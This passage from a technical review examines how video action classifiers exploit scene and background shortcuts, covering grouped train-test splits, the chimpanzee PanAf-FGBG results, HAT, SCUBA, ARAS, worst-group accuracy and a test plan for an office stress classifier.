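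An older method gives some idea of the size of the effect. Sadanand and Corso (2012), in *Action Bank*, described each clip by how well it matched 205 short action templates, and reported 57.9% accuracy on UCF50. *Action Recognition based on Subdivision-Fusion Model* (2015) gives 76.4% for the same features when the split ignores groups. The 57.9% probably comes from a split that kept groups together, since *Cross-label Suppression* (2017) attributes a grouped five-fold test to the Action Bank paper. If so, ignoring the groups raised accuracy by 18.5 points. A little of that may come from extra training data, because the ungrouped test had ten folds and so trained on 90% of the clips instead of 80%.

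The Action Bank templates respond to direction of movement and are meant to ignore appearance, so a shared room seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Clips from one video also share a viewpoint, camera movement and often a person.

Information about a person can leak between training and test sets even when the network receives no images. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, criticises a gesture classifier for rescue drones that scored over 99% using only the positions of 18 body joints. The data came from six people, and the test set was a random 10% of the samples. Varga points out that with only six people, a tenth of the data can't consist of whole people, so the same people must appear in both sets. The classifier could have learned their body proportions and habits of movement.

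This argument proves the overlap but not how many points it added. Varga also argues that the accuracy curves look too smooth and reports that three language models agreed, but this evidence is weaker. A test on a seventh person would be far more informative.

### Chimpanzees at new locations

The most detailed measurement of how much test scores rise when training and test clips share locations comes from footage of wild chimpanzees. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) describes 5,070 pairs of 15-second clips from motion-triggered cameras at 389 locations in six African countries. One clip in each pair shows a chimpanzee, and the other shows the same place without one, usually filmed within an hour of the first. Volunteers labelled what the chimpanzees were doing, and the researchers sorted the labels into 14 classes. A clip can have several labels.

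Brookes and colleagues split the clips into training and test sets in two ways. In the first, clips from the same camera location can appear in both sets. In the second, a scene-disjoint split, each location appears in only one set. The mix of behaviours is about the same in both splits.

They scored the networks by mean average precision. For each behaviour, the evaluator ranks the test clips by the network's score for it. At every clip that really shows the behaviour, the evaluator calculates what share of the clips ranked so far also show it, and the average of these shares is the average precision, AP. With C behaviours,

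mAP = (1/C) Σ AP_c

which is 100% for a perfect ranking. A baseline that receives no video and knows only how common each behaviour is scores just under 15%.

The table gives the results for three models, all of which started from weights learned on Kinetics. The 2D ResNet-50 applies its filters to each frame separately, the 3D version uses filters that span several frames, and MViT-V2 is a transformer.

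| Network | Trained on | Shared locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D ResNet-50 | Clips with chimpanzees | 41.28% | 18.08% |
| 2D ResNet-50 | Empty backgrounds | 30.03% | 18.27% |
| 2D ResNet-50 | Both, features combined | 44.99% | 18.84% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Clips with chimpanzees | 49.32% | 30.89% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Empty backgrounds | 31.72% | 21.38% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Both, features combined | 53.57% | 39.17% |
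| MViT-V2 | Clips with chimpanzees | 51.54% | 35.29% |
| MViT-V2 | Empty backgrounds | 32.74% | 24.00% |
| MViT-V2 | Both, features combined | 53.49% | 38.09% |
| No-vision baseline | Label frequencies | 14.73% | 14.87% |

On shared locations, the 2D network scores slightly below the others. On new locations, it scores only three points above a baseline that uses no video. It kept 12% of its advantage over the baseline, compared with 46% for the 3D network and 55% for MViT-V2. An engineer with only the shared-location scores would have had no warning of this drop.

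The fall doesn't measure the effect of the background alone, because a new location probably also brings different chimpanzees and another camera angle. The experiment can't separate these effects.

To measure how well the background alone predicts the labels, Brookes and colleagues trained networks on the empty clips, giving each one its partner's labels, and then tested them on clips with chimpanzees. At shared locations, the 3D network and MViT-V2 reached about 64% of their normal scores. That overstates the contribution of the background, because the baseline already scores nearly 15%. Counting only the score above the baseline, the share is about half. Some of this is useful context, because chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed at termite mounds. The result also doesn't show how much the networks trained on ordinary clips relied on the background.

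The researchers also made artificial backgrounds by painting over the chimpanzee with the frame's average colour. Networks trained on these tended to score slightly higher than those trained on truly empty clips, probably because the painted patch still shows the animal's position and outline. Experiments that paint out a person may exaggerate the role of the background for the same reason.

Another of their experiments shows how a test on shared locations can hide a drop in performance. They added empty frames to the training clips until, on average, about half of the network's input showed no chimpanzee. MViT-V2's average precision, pooled across all behaviours, fell by 0.38 points on shared locations and 6.42 points on new ones.

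The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar problem in two driving datasets that contain repeated recordings of the same places. Scores for mapping the road fell significantly when researchers separated the training and test areas, and the new split cast doubt on earlier conclusions about which designs work best.

### Using the empty clips

Extra information about the background improved the 3D network's score at new locations, even though moving to a new location lowers the scores so much. Brookes and colleagues froze one network trained on chimpanzee clips and another trained on empty clips, then trained a small classifier on their combined features. This raised the 3D score at new locations from 30.89% to 39.17%.

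The combined classifier may use the background as context, or it may use the background features to identify and discount the part of the other network's features that comes from the place. These two possibilities would have opposite implications for the office classifier. Combining two networks often helps anyway, so combining two that were both trained on chimpanzee clips would have been a useful comparison.

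Their method of background subtraction discounts the place deliberately. During training, it replaces the features of a clip, z_F, with

z = z_F − (1 − α) z_B

where z_B holds the features of the empty partner clip and α rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore begins with the features of the place fully subtracted and ends with nothing subtracted, so the finished network doesn't need an empty clip for each new video. With α rising at a steady rate, the score at new locations went from 30.89% to 36.31% for the 3D network and from 35.29% to 39.04% for MViT-V2.

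This did not help the 2D network, but the cruder method of subtracting the empty clip's pixels raised its score at new locations from 18.08% to 25.84%. Pixel subtraction lowered the other two networks' scores there. Neither method helped all three networks, and even with the gains, all three still scored much lower at new locations than at familiar ones.

A stock contributor could film each set empty before the actors arrive. But the wildlife cameras were fixed in place, and a moving camera would make it harder to match the empty clip to the one with actors.

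### Training on common pairs, testing on rare ones

A test on new locations may still show actions in their usual kinds of place. In *Identifying Auxiliary or Adversarial Tasks Using Necessary Condition Analysis*, Su, Kwong and colleagues (2022) avoided this by training on common pairs of action and scene and testing on rare ones, with no pair in both sets. They used HVU, a collection of 572,000 videos with labels for both actions and scenes, and kept videos that had a scene label and an action with at least 124 examples.

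Many videos have several scene labels, so Su and colleagues split the data in two ways. The first represents each video by whichever of its scenes is most common for its action. If that action-scene pair is rare, the video's other scenes must be at least as rare for that action, so the test contains only unusual videos. The second uses the least common scene instead and puts only the most common pairs in training, so the training videos show each action in only a few scenes.

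| Network | Original split | Rarest pairs tested | Only commonest pairs trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | 43.40% | 30.77% | 39.87% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 52.63% | 36.86% | 45.12% |

The drops in the table are hard to interpret because the three splits contain different videos and different sets of actions. Rare pairs may also have a higher rate of labelling mistakes, since an action with the wrong label will often seem to be happening in an unusual place.

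Comparing two networks on the same split avoids most of this. Su and colleagues trained a second 3D ResNet-50 to recognise objects as well as actions, while discouraging it from recognising scenes. The second network beat the ordinary one by 0.5 points on the original split, but by 2.7 and 3.3 points on the rare-pair splits. An engineer who tested only on the original split would have had little reason to prefer it.

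Su and colleagues also asked three people which actions need a particular scene. The three judged that only about 8% do, such as ice swimming, which needs a body of water. For most actions, then, a rare pairing of action and scene is still possible, as being stressed at home clearly is.

### How to split a set of stock clips

These designs suggest a procedure for stock footage. Nobody has measured how well it works on staged clips, but each step removes a kind of overlap described earlier.

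1. Record the contributor, shoot, location and actors for every clip. Where a library doesn't list the shoot, upload dates, numbered titles and matching furniture can help to identify it.
2. Put clips that share any of these in one group. If clips A and B share an actor, and B and C share a room, all three belong together.
3. Search for near-duplicates across groups, and merge any groups that contain them. A perceptual hash is useful for this. It turns a frame into a short code that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture.
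4. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test.
5. Count the clips and the shoots for each pair of label and setting in each part.

The records matter because they are difficult to reconstruct later. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 benchmark datasets of time series, such as sensor readings, and found that 41 had test sets that weren't independent of the training set. Sixty-five of the 128 lacked the information needed to check a different criterion, whether the sources were properly separated.

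Near-duplicates appear even in carefully maintained collections. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap between training and evaluation images in every still-image dataset it analysed. The rate for the ImageNet test images was 1.54% by a strict criterion and 1.95% by a looser one. Stock footage could easily have more overlap, since a contributor can sell the same clip through several libraries under different titles.

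Linking clips by every shared feature can produce one enormous group, for example if many contributors hire the same studio. An engineer may then have to discard the clips that connect two large groups, or allow some actors to appear in both the training and test sets while keeping each room in only one. The validation clips need to be separated from the training clips just as carefully. Engineers use them to choose between networks and to decide when to stop training, so if the same rooms appear in both sets, the choice favours whichever network is best at recognising rooms.

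The count in step 5 can show that the test is impossible. In the office example, the 500 stressed clips could come from 20 shoots, only one of them in a home. Whether that shoot goes into training or the test, the other set will contain no stressed people at home. Each pair needs at least two shoots, and preferably many more. The number of shoots is also a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of clips.

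### New offices are still offices

Even a perfect scene-disjoint split can miss the shortcut. If contributors tend to film stress in glass-walled offices, the test will contain offices that are new to the network but still have glass walls. The room rule from the office example would still score about 95%, as it did on the training clips.

The chimpanzee results provide some evidence for this. When trained only on empty backgrounds and tested at new locations, the two stronger network designs scored 21.38% and 24.00%, compared with 14.87% for the no-vision baseline. They could not have memorised those locations, so they must have learned something about which kinds of place go with which behaviour.

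The same problem appears more starkly in still images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) discusses ColoredMNIST, a benchmark with several sets of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label. Standard methods kept high accuracy on a new set if colour predicted the same labels as in training, and did badly only when the link was reversed. Lynch and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that test on new kinds of image. One of these benchmarks uses test pictures taken several years after the training pictures but doesn't reverse the spurious correlations.

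A poor score at new locations doesn't prove that the network took a shortcut, either. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that in standard benchmarks of this kind, the style of a set of images has no link with the label, so a network may do worse simply because the new style is unfamiliar. A classifier that has never relied on offices to detect stress could still make mistakes on footage of a dim office.

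### Worst-group accuracy

To check for reliance on offices in general, an engineer has to look separately at the clips that break the usual pairing. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue, does this. For a classifier F, labels y and cues c, the formula is

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, c) of P(F(x) = y | label y, cue c)

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of stressed people in offices and calm people at home, which are the usual pairs. Suppose it is right on only 30% of stressed people at home and calm people in offices. In a test with the same mix as the training clips, its average accuracy is

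0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 30% = 94.6%

If all four combinations are equally common, the average is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 30% = 64%

The worst-group accuracy is 30% in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common each combination is. If the test includes enough clips of each combination, the engineer can get the 64% figure without filming new ones, by averaging the four accuracies with equal weight.

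An engineer who compares two classifiers by average accuracy could easily choose the worse one because it scores one point higher on the usual pairs.

Worst-group accuracy should still be measured on a grouped split, which keeps all takes from one shoot in either the training set or the test set. Suppose all the clips of stressed people at home come from one shoot. If a random split puts some of those takes in each set, the network can memorise that home and label the test takes correctly. Its worst-group accuracy might then be high, although it would fail in other homes.

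Small groups also make accuracy figures uncertain. With 25 independent clips, a measured accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 9 points. Takes from the same shoot aren't independent, so the error is usually larger when a group includes them. Picking the lowest of many uncertain figures also makes a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose 100 combinations have three independent test clips each, and the classifier's true accuracy is 70% on all of them. The chance of getting all three clips wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one combination scores zero. An engineer should set a minimum number of clips and shoots per combination before relying on the lowest score.

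The measure also covers only labelled cues, so grouping the clips by room wouldn't reveal a reliance on close-ups. If a library has no clips of stressed people at home, the engineer will have to film some or edit existing clips to put the person in a different room.

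## Which out-of-distribution tests show what a classifier relies on?

Researchers test action classifiers on edited clips and on real clips of actions in unusual settings. In the most informative tests, a person does one action against a background associated with another, and researchers count how often the classifier predicts the action that matches the background. Most of the tests below start from YouTube videos or television broadcasts, and none uses staged stock clips.

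### People in the wrong scene

The Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) makes test clips automatically. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, describe how it processes a collection of labelled videos:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to people in each frame.
2. For background-only clips, a second network removes the people and fills the gap with plausible scenery.
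3. For human-only clips, the software keeps the people and paints everything else in the average colour of the whole dataset. The average colour of the clip itself would give too much away, since a green surround suggests a sports field.
4. For action-swap clips, the software pastes the people from one clip onto the background-only version of another.

In 2022, Chung and colleagues ran HAT on 74 publicly available models trained on Kinetics, which has 400 action labels. When the background came from a random clip of a different action, the models predicted the person's action in 16.8% of clips on average and the action from the background clip in 29.5%. Random guessing would produce each of these labels in 0.25% of clips.

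The toolkit also divides a model's accuracy on background-only clips by its accuracy on the original clips. This ratio was around 0.7 for all the models, and the same ratio for human-only clips was around 0.3. The 0.7 shows that the background alone is often enough to identify the action. Chung and colleagues take it to mean that about 70% of the accuracy comes from outside the person, but the two ratios aren't shares of a total. Both would be 1 if the person alone and the background alone were each enough to identify every action. Only the swapped clips show which one a model follows when the person and the background indicate different actions.

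Small differences in the ratio also mean little. Models of one design trained on 8, 5 and 3 frames per clip had ratios of 0.679, 0.683 and 0.694. This fits the idea that networks trained on too few frames rely more on the setting, but the effect is tiny.

Editing the clips for HAT leaves traces, such as ragged outlines, missing fingers and smears where a person used to be, and a model might fail because of them. HAT partly controls for this by pasting the person onto the background of another clip of the same action. The table gives the results for a large version of SlowFast, which scored 78.10% on the original clips.

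| Source of the new background | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | 69.6% | (same label) |
| Action with similar scenes | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Random other action | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Action with very different scenes | 15.4% | 40.0% |

All four rows involve the same cutting and pasting, so the editing can't explain why SlowFast did so much worse in the lower three. The control isn't perfect, because the person and background in the top row share a label, so the network could classify a clip from the background even if the person was badly cut out. SlowFast scored 56.14% on background-only clips. The 69.6% therefore doesn't prove that a pasted person is as easy to recognise as an unedited one.

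HAT's swapped clips come only from the 5,631 of 19,877 Kinetics validation clips in which people fill between 5% and 50% of every frame.

### Where the coffee mug belongs

HAT treats anything a person holds as background. When it moves someone drinking coffee into a new scene, it leaves the mug behind, so the person lifts an empty hand. What Chung and colleagues call background bias therefore includes reliance on tools and instruments, which are foreground cues.

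An earlier experiment separated people from backgrounds differently than HAT did and got the opposite result. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) tracked each person in Kinetics with a rectangular box, painted either the boxes or everything outside them grey, and tested a convolutional network trained on ordinary clips. The network scored 74.5% on ordinary clips, 45.7% with only the boxes visible and 38.7% with the boxes hidden. HAT's models scored about 20% on people and roughly 50% to 60% on backgrounds.

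The boxes probably account for much of this difference. A box around a person drinking coffee includes the mug, and a box around a skier includes some snow. The experiments also used different networks, and HAT filled the gaps with scenery instead of grey. These classifiers do seem to use a lot of information from outside the human outline, but whether they rely on the background more than on the person depends on what counts as background. Before testing the office classifier, an engineer would have to decide whether to group a laptop with the room or with the employee.

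### New backgrounds and frozen people

Li and colleagues, who made the conflict videos with a frozen second person, also built two tests, SCUBA and SCUFO. SCUBA keeps the moving people in a clip but replaces the background with a still image, which can be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated image of a place in some artistic style, or a pattern of coloured stripes. For Kinetics clips, it also keeps other prominent objects, so the mug is more likely to stay in the person's hand. SCUFO repeats one random frame from each SCUBA clip, which removes all movement.

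Neither score means much alone. A classifier could do well on SCUBA by recognising swimsuits and tennis rackets, and it could get a low score on SCUFO, where low is supposed to be good, by recognising nothing at all. Li and colleagues therefore combine the two into contrasted accuracy. With N clips, and a bracket that counts 1 when its content is true,

contrasted accuracy = (1/N) Σ [right on SCUBA clip i and wrong on its frozen copy]

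This equals the SCUBA accuracy minus the share of clips that the classifier gets right both moving and frozen.

The table gives scores on Kinetics for Swin-T, UniFormerV2 and TSM, a convolutional network that exchanges some features between neighbouring frames. Li, Liu and colleagues report the figures for UniFormerV2, the large CLIP-based network, in the *Supplementary Material* to the same paper.

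| Network | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO (lower is better) | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.13% | 37.39% | 17.22% | 22.80% |
| Swin-T | 73.95% | 41.74% | 18.17% | 25.93% |
| UniFormerV2 | 88.12% | 69.21% | 44.44% | 27.06% |

On SCUBA, which tests whether a model recognises what people do regardless of where they are, UniFormerV2 beats Swin-T by 27 points. Nearly all of this advantage comes from clips that it can also label from a single frame. UniFormerV2 is right on both the SCUBA and single-frame versions of 42.15% of the clips (69.21% − 27.06%), compared with 15.81% for Swin-T. Its contrasted accuracy, the share of clips it gets right on SCUBA but wrong from a single frame, is only about one point higher.

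Whether that is a fault depends on the behaviour. Li and colleagues treat a high SCUFO score as a sign that a network relies on clothes and equipment, but a frozen frame also shows posture, as in the conflict videos. A clip that the network can recognise from posture alone doesn't count towards contrasted accuracy, even if the network would also have recognised the movement. This measure suits pairs such as opening and closing a drawer, where one frame shouldn't be enough. It would be a poor main score for the office classifier, because a hand pressed over the eyes is reasonable evidence of stress whether or not the hand moves.

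To check that the actions survived the editing, Li and colleagues paid people online to watch the clips. At least two of three viewers recognised the action in 85.19% of the Kinetics SCUBA clips, which shows that the clips are usable. However, this figure isn't directly comparable with the networks' scores, because the viewers only had to say whether the moving parts showed a named action, while the networks had to pick one label out of 400.

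### When the background was never a clue

A sign language test shows how far accuracy can fall when a classifier has never used the background as a clue. *Signing Outside the Studio* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that turn a video of someone signing into a sequence of written words. The networks had trained on PHOENIX-2014, a collection of weather forecasts with a plain studio background. The researchers cut the signers out of the 629 test videos and placed them on photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes.

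They measured the word error rate, which counts the mistakes in the network's output against the correct sequence:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct sequence

The word error rate of VAC, a strong network, rose from 22.3% in the studio to 67.5% on one set of scenes. The rate for a simpler baseline rose from 33.2% to 101.2%. It can exceed 100% if the network outputs many extra words.

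Oh and colleagues describe the networks as biased towards the training background. In a sense they are, but this bias isn't a shortcut as defined here, because the studio looked much the same whatever the person was signing and so couldn't predict any word. A more likely explanation is that training never required the networks to separate a signer from a cluttered scene. Heatmaps suggest that VAC sometimes responded to other people in the photographs.

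A classifier trained on stock clips of actors in front of white backdrops could fail in a real office even if the backdrop had no link with the label. HAT counts how often a model names the action that belongs to the new background, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy. An unfamiliar background would cause errors, but there is no reason those errors would so often be that background's action.

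Two other results from Oh and colleagues indicate that traces of editing probably explain little of the rise to 67.5%. When they trained VAC on clips with pasted backgrounds, drawn from more than a million scene photographs, its error rate on the edited test videos was 24.1%, so the cut-out signers are evidently still readable. The traces could still confuse a network that wasn't trained on them, but the second result makes this less likely. They trained another version of VAC on clips blended with just ten scene photographs, without cutting anyone out, and added a component meant to separate the signer from the background. Its training clips had no cut-out edges either, and its error rate on the edited videos was 26.1%.

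Heavier editing can ruin a test. *PrivHAR-Bench* (Ansari, 2026) edited clips of 15 actions from UCF-101 to hide people's identities. In the harshest published test, software shuffled small blocks of pixels within a box around the person and blacked out everything else. On these clips, a network trained on clips edited the same way scored 53.5%, while one trained on clear clips scored 4.8%, slightly below the 6.7% expected from guessing. The edited clips therefore still contained information about the action, but the network trained on clear clips couldn't use it. Shuffling is far more drastic than pasting, so these figures can't be used to estimate the size of the problem in HAT or SCUBA.

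SCUBA scores depend on what the replacement background looks like, even though neither a random place nor a pattern of stripes indicates the correct action. On HMDB51, Li and colleagues report that TSM scored 45.09% with photographs of places and 26.84% with stripes. On UCF-101, Swin-T did better with stripes (54.94%) than with photographs (37.63%). Photographs, unlike stripes, can suggest a wrong action, but stripes look less like anything in the training clips, and the networks seem to differ in which of these problems lowers their scores more. Testing with only one kind of background could easily rank two networks in the wrong order.

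### Real clips in unusual settings

Unedited clips avoid all of these problems, but they are expensive to collect and hard to control. The Mimetics dataset contains 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions. In one, a mime artist plays an imaginary violin. In another, football players pretend to bowl on a football pitch, and the network classifies the clip as "shooting goal (soccer)". Weinzaepfel and Rogez intended the clips only for testing, and they noted for each one whether an object or the scene still gives a clue to the action. They report that convolutional networks did badly on the mimes, and that methods based on estimated body posture depended less on context.

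With about 14 clips per action, the scores for individual actions must be very rough. It's also debatable whether someone without a violin is playing the violin, so a classifier that doesn't apply the label isn't clearly wrong. Mimes also exaggerate their movements, so a classifier could do well on them and still fail on people who aren't performing.

The ARAS dataset shows people actually performing an action in an unexpected place. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, searched YouTube for combinations such as ice skating on a clear lake or eating watermelon on a farm, checked the results by hand, and kept 1,038 clips of 104 Kinetics actions. Most of the other Kinetics actions can't be shown in an unexpected place, either because the label names the setting, as in "biking through snow", or because the action requires it, as in "jumping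 into pool".

They also split Kinetics itself by scene, much as Su and colleagues did with HVU. For each of 200 actions, they took the test clips from its rarest kinds of scene and the training clips from the rest. The table compares two convolutional networks trained on the more common scenes. TSN processes each frame separately, while SlowOnly has filters that span several frames.

| Test clips | TSN | SlowOnly |
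|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kinetics clips, 200 actions | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| Rarest scenes in Kinetics, 200 actions | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| ARAS clips, 64 of the 200 actions | 55.8% | 51.0% |

Both networks lost between 20 and 24 points, but the test was harsher than usual because their training clips excluded rare scenes. Versions trained on all of Kinetics scored about 17 points lower on the full ARAS set than on ordinary clips.

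As with the chimpanzee clips, these drops don't isolate the effect of the background, since a frozen lake also differs from an ice rink in light, camera distance and clothing. The ARAS clips also cover fewer actions than the ordinary clips, and those actions may be easier or harder than average.

Duan and colleagues trained TSN ten times and found that its ARAS accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. They conclude that a difference of more than 0.8 points is statistically significant. But this only covers the randomness of training. With 640 clips and an accuracy of 55.8%, the choice of clips adds a standard error of about 2 points to any single score. (It matters less when two networks take the test on the same clips.)

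UniFormerV2 did much better on ARAS than the older networks, scoring 81.77% against 60.17% for Swin-T. It may be better at classifying rare scenes, but it was also trained on a larger video collection. Duan and colleagues checked for overlap only with the Kinetics-400 training clips, so that larger collection may have included some of the test videos.

### Do the tests agree?

Li and colleagues trained Swin-T on Kinetics in eight ways, seven of which used some technique to vary the clips or reduce bias. They ranked the eight versions by their scores on each test and compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient,

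ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a version's two ranks and n is the number of versions. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was below 0.75 for every pair of tests, and they conclude that no test can replace another. Their published scores give about 0.40 for SCUBA and ARAS, and about 0.71 for SCUBA and the conflict videos.

Eight versions are too few to estimate the strength of these correlations well. Two unrelated rankings of eight items would have a correlation of at least 0.71, positive or negative, about 6% of the time, and a strong relationship could easily produce 0.40 by chance. The tests plausibly measure different things, given how they work, but the coefficients add little support for that conclusion.

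Chung and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Across different models, accuracy on Mimetics correlated strongly with the share of HAT's swapped clips in which the model identified the person's action. These were different tests, but there is probably another reason for the disagreement. Their models varied a lot in overall ability, and a better model tends to do better on most tests. The eight versions of Swin-T were all within two points of one another on ordinary clips, so general ability could hardly affect their ranking. The tests may rank two very different models the same way and still give conflicting results about whether a change in training helped.

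Choosing a training method by its SCUBA score can favor one that barely helps on real clips. FAME, for example, pastes the moving part of a training clip onto other backgrounds, which is close to what SCUBA does to test clips. It raised Swin-T's accuracy on SCUBA from 41.74% to 48.79%, the best result of the eight training methods. On ARAS, which uses real clips in rare scenes, accuracy rose only from 60.17% to 60.37%, and the SCUFO result got three points worse.

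A good test changes what will change in use and does not repeat an edit from training. If a classifier will be used in new rooms, swapped backgrounds are a good first check because they are easy to make and isolate the cue, but the final judgment should rest on real clips. SCUFO and the conflict videos are worth adding when clothing or equipment might reveal the label. These tests cover only cues that the evaluator has thought of, but a search for counterfactual videos can find others.

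### A test plan for the office classifier

The office classifier has only two labels, so an engineer can film every combination of behaviour and room instead of relying on edited clips.

The first test is to film the same people behaving the same way in different rooms. Suppose the engineer hires 20 actors who appear in none of the training clips and films each of them acting stressed and acting calm, in both a glass-walled office and a home, for a total of 80 clips. Each actor should wear the same clothes throughout, and the camera should stay at the same distance. The engineer should use several offices and several homes, all new to the classifier, so that the result doesn't apply to only one pair of rooms.

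Two numbers summarise the result. The room effect is how much more often the classifier outputs "stressed" in offices than in homes, averaged over the two behaviours. The behaviour effect is how much more often it outputs "stressed" when the actor acts stressed, averaged over the two kinds of room. The table gives both effects for classifiers from the earlier invented examples, with all four combinations of room and behaviour equally common.

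| Classifier | Room effect | Behaviour effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the room | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Right on 98% of usual pairs and 30% of unusual ones | 0.68 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Uses only behaviour, right on 80% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 80% |

The room effect shows whether a classifier relies on the room, which accuracy alone can't show. A classifier that ignored the room but was bad at recognising people's behaviour could also score 64%, with the same behaviour effect of 0.28. Its room effect would be zero, so the engineer would know that finding more varied rooms wouldn't fix the problem.

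Actors never repeat a performance exactly, so each should do at least two takes of every combination. If the classifier's label often changes between takes in the same room, a few changes between rooms are weak evidence that it relies on the room. The engineer can also cut an actor out of one take and paste the same performance into both kinds of room. Some of the pasted clips should keep the actor in the original kind of room to control for the editing.

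The second part is to film each room empty, from the same camera position. The classifier still has to give a label. If it labels the offices "stressed" and the homes "calm", the room alone is enough to produce the label. The swapped rooms are still needed to test whether the room outweighs a visible person. If every empty room gets the same label, the engineer learns very little, because an empty room may be too unlike the training clips for the label to mean anything.

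The third part is footage from the real workplace, recorded with the employees' consent and with the cameras that the finished system will use. If the system will also process video calls from people's homes, the test needs those too. The hardest problem is deciding who was stressed. Viewers might judge by the room, as the classifier does, so asking the employees how they felt at the time would be better. Recording the same people at the same desks on stressful and quiet days stops the room from predicting the answer. Even with one clip from each of 50 people, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

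If a classifier passes the swapped-room test but fails on the workplace footage, the cause is probably the acting, the cameras or the lighting rather than the room. To separate the acting from the other two, the engineer could film some of the actors at the employees' desks with the workplace cameras. If the classifier labels the actors correctly there but mislabels the employees, it has probably learned to recognize acted stress.

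## Do video-language models rely on the setting too?

A company that wants to find stressed employees in video can now use a general model already trained on large collections of images, video and text, instead of training its own classifier. These models rely on the setting too, although in a comparison from December 2025, a video-language model relied on it somewhat less than an ordinary classifier did. Video-language models take video and text and answer in text. The test clips come from YouTube, sports broadcasts and people's homes, not from stock libraries. Most of the models tested are fairly small and open. The only commercial one is GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the results may not hold for the much larger systems of 2026.

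### Using a general model as a classifier

CLIP, the network that matches images with text, can act as a classifier without any further training. An engineer writes each label as a short text, and the prediction is the label k whose text features yₖ are most similar to the picture's features x:

prediction = the label k with the largest x·yₖ

To add a label, the engineer only has to write another text description. But CLIP takes one image at a time, so the engineer has to choose a frame from the video or combine the results from several.

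A video-language model answers questions about a clip. An engineer can ask whether a label applies, or list several labels and ask which one fits. An image network, often CLIP, turns a sample of frames into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes these tokens together with the question. It has also learned from text which actions usually happen in which places, so it may have associations that don't come from video.

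### A person from one clip, a background from another

In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches on clips from HAT, the toolkit that pastes people from one clip onto the background of another. They measured human accuracy, the share of clips labelled with the person's action, and background error, the share labelled with the background's action. The two scores don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also label a clip with an unrelated action. In the table, SlowOnly is an ordinary video classifier, SigLIP 2 works like CLIP, and InternVL3 is a video-language model, shown with 8 billion and 78 billion parameters.

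| Model | Labels offered | Human accuracy | Background error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 400 | 11.71% | 26.24% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32% | 15.07% |
| SigLIP 2 | 400 | 4.06% | 20.01% |
| SlowOnly | 5 | 35.81% | 55.41% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25% | 53.66% |
| SigLIP 2 | 5 | 25.46% | 58.91% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.29% | 48.84% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.73% | 48.39% |

The five labels were the person's action, the background's action and three random others. Guessing would give 20% on each score, far more than with all 400 labels, so the top three rows aren't comparable with the rest.

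When CLIP chose one of the two actions, it chose the background's action 78% of the time, compared with 69% for SlowOnly. CLIP's background error was still lower, at 15.07% compared with 26.24%, because it chose neither action in about 81% of the clips.

The background mattered most when it was distinctive. On clips with a weather forecast background, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time and gave the person's action 3.64% of the time. On clips with a background from ballet videos, it never answered "dancing ballet". However, CLIP received only the middle frame of each clip, and a forecast is a sensible guess if that frame shows someone standing in front of a weather map.

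With five labels to choose from, InternVL3-8B chose the background's action in 55% of the clips where it chose either that or the human's action, compared with 61% for SlowOnly and 65% for CLIP. Some of its advantage over CLIP may come from having several frames, since Zhou and colleagues found that giving InternVL3 more frames raised its human accuracy and lowered its background error. Using a larger model hardly changed the background error, and the 78-billion-parameter version had higher human accuracy mainly because it chose the three unrelated labels less often (5.9% instead of 10.9%).

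### Asking the model to ignore the background

Zhou and colleagues also tried different prompts on GPT-4o mini. With a neutral question, its human accuracy was 39.14% and its background error was 51.40%. Telling it to focus on the person and ignore the background raised human accuracy to 40.92% and lowered background error to 46.99%. Putting "a video of a human" before each option lowered background error to 46.65%, but it also lowered human accuracy to 33.93%, so the main effect was that the model chose unrelated actions more often.

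They then had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, write 20 more prompts, showing it each prompt's scores before it wrote the next. With the best prompt, which included an instruction to ignore where the video takes place, the model being tested reached 46.70% human accuracy and 41.55% background error. This was a real improvement, but the model still chose the action that matched the background in about four clips out of ten.

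The 20 prompts give much the same instruction, yet ten had a human accuracy above 45% and the other ten were below 41%. The reason for this split isn't obvious from the wording. An engineer who adds "ignore the background" to a prompt therefore can't assume that it works, and should test the exact wording on clips with swapped backgrounds.

### Boxing in a library

Another test uses real clips of actions in unusual places. In March 2025, Bae, Kim and colleagues published UNSCENE, a benchmark of 1,320 YouTube videos, in *MASH-VLM*. In 719 of the videos, someone does something in an unexpected place, such as boxing in a library. The other 601 show places without people, such as a snowy mountain.

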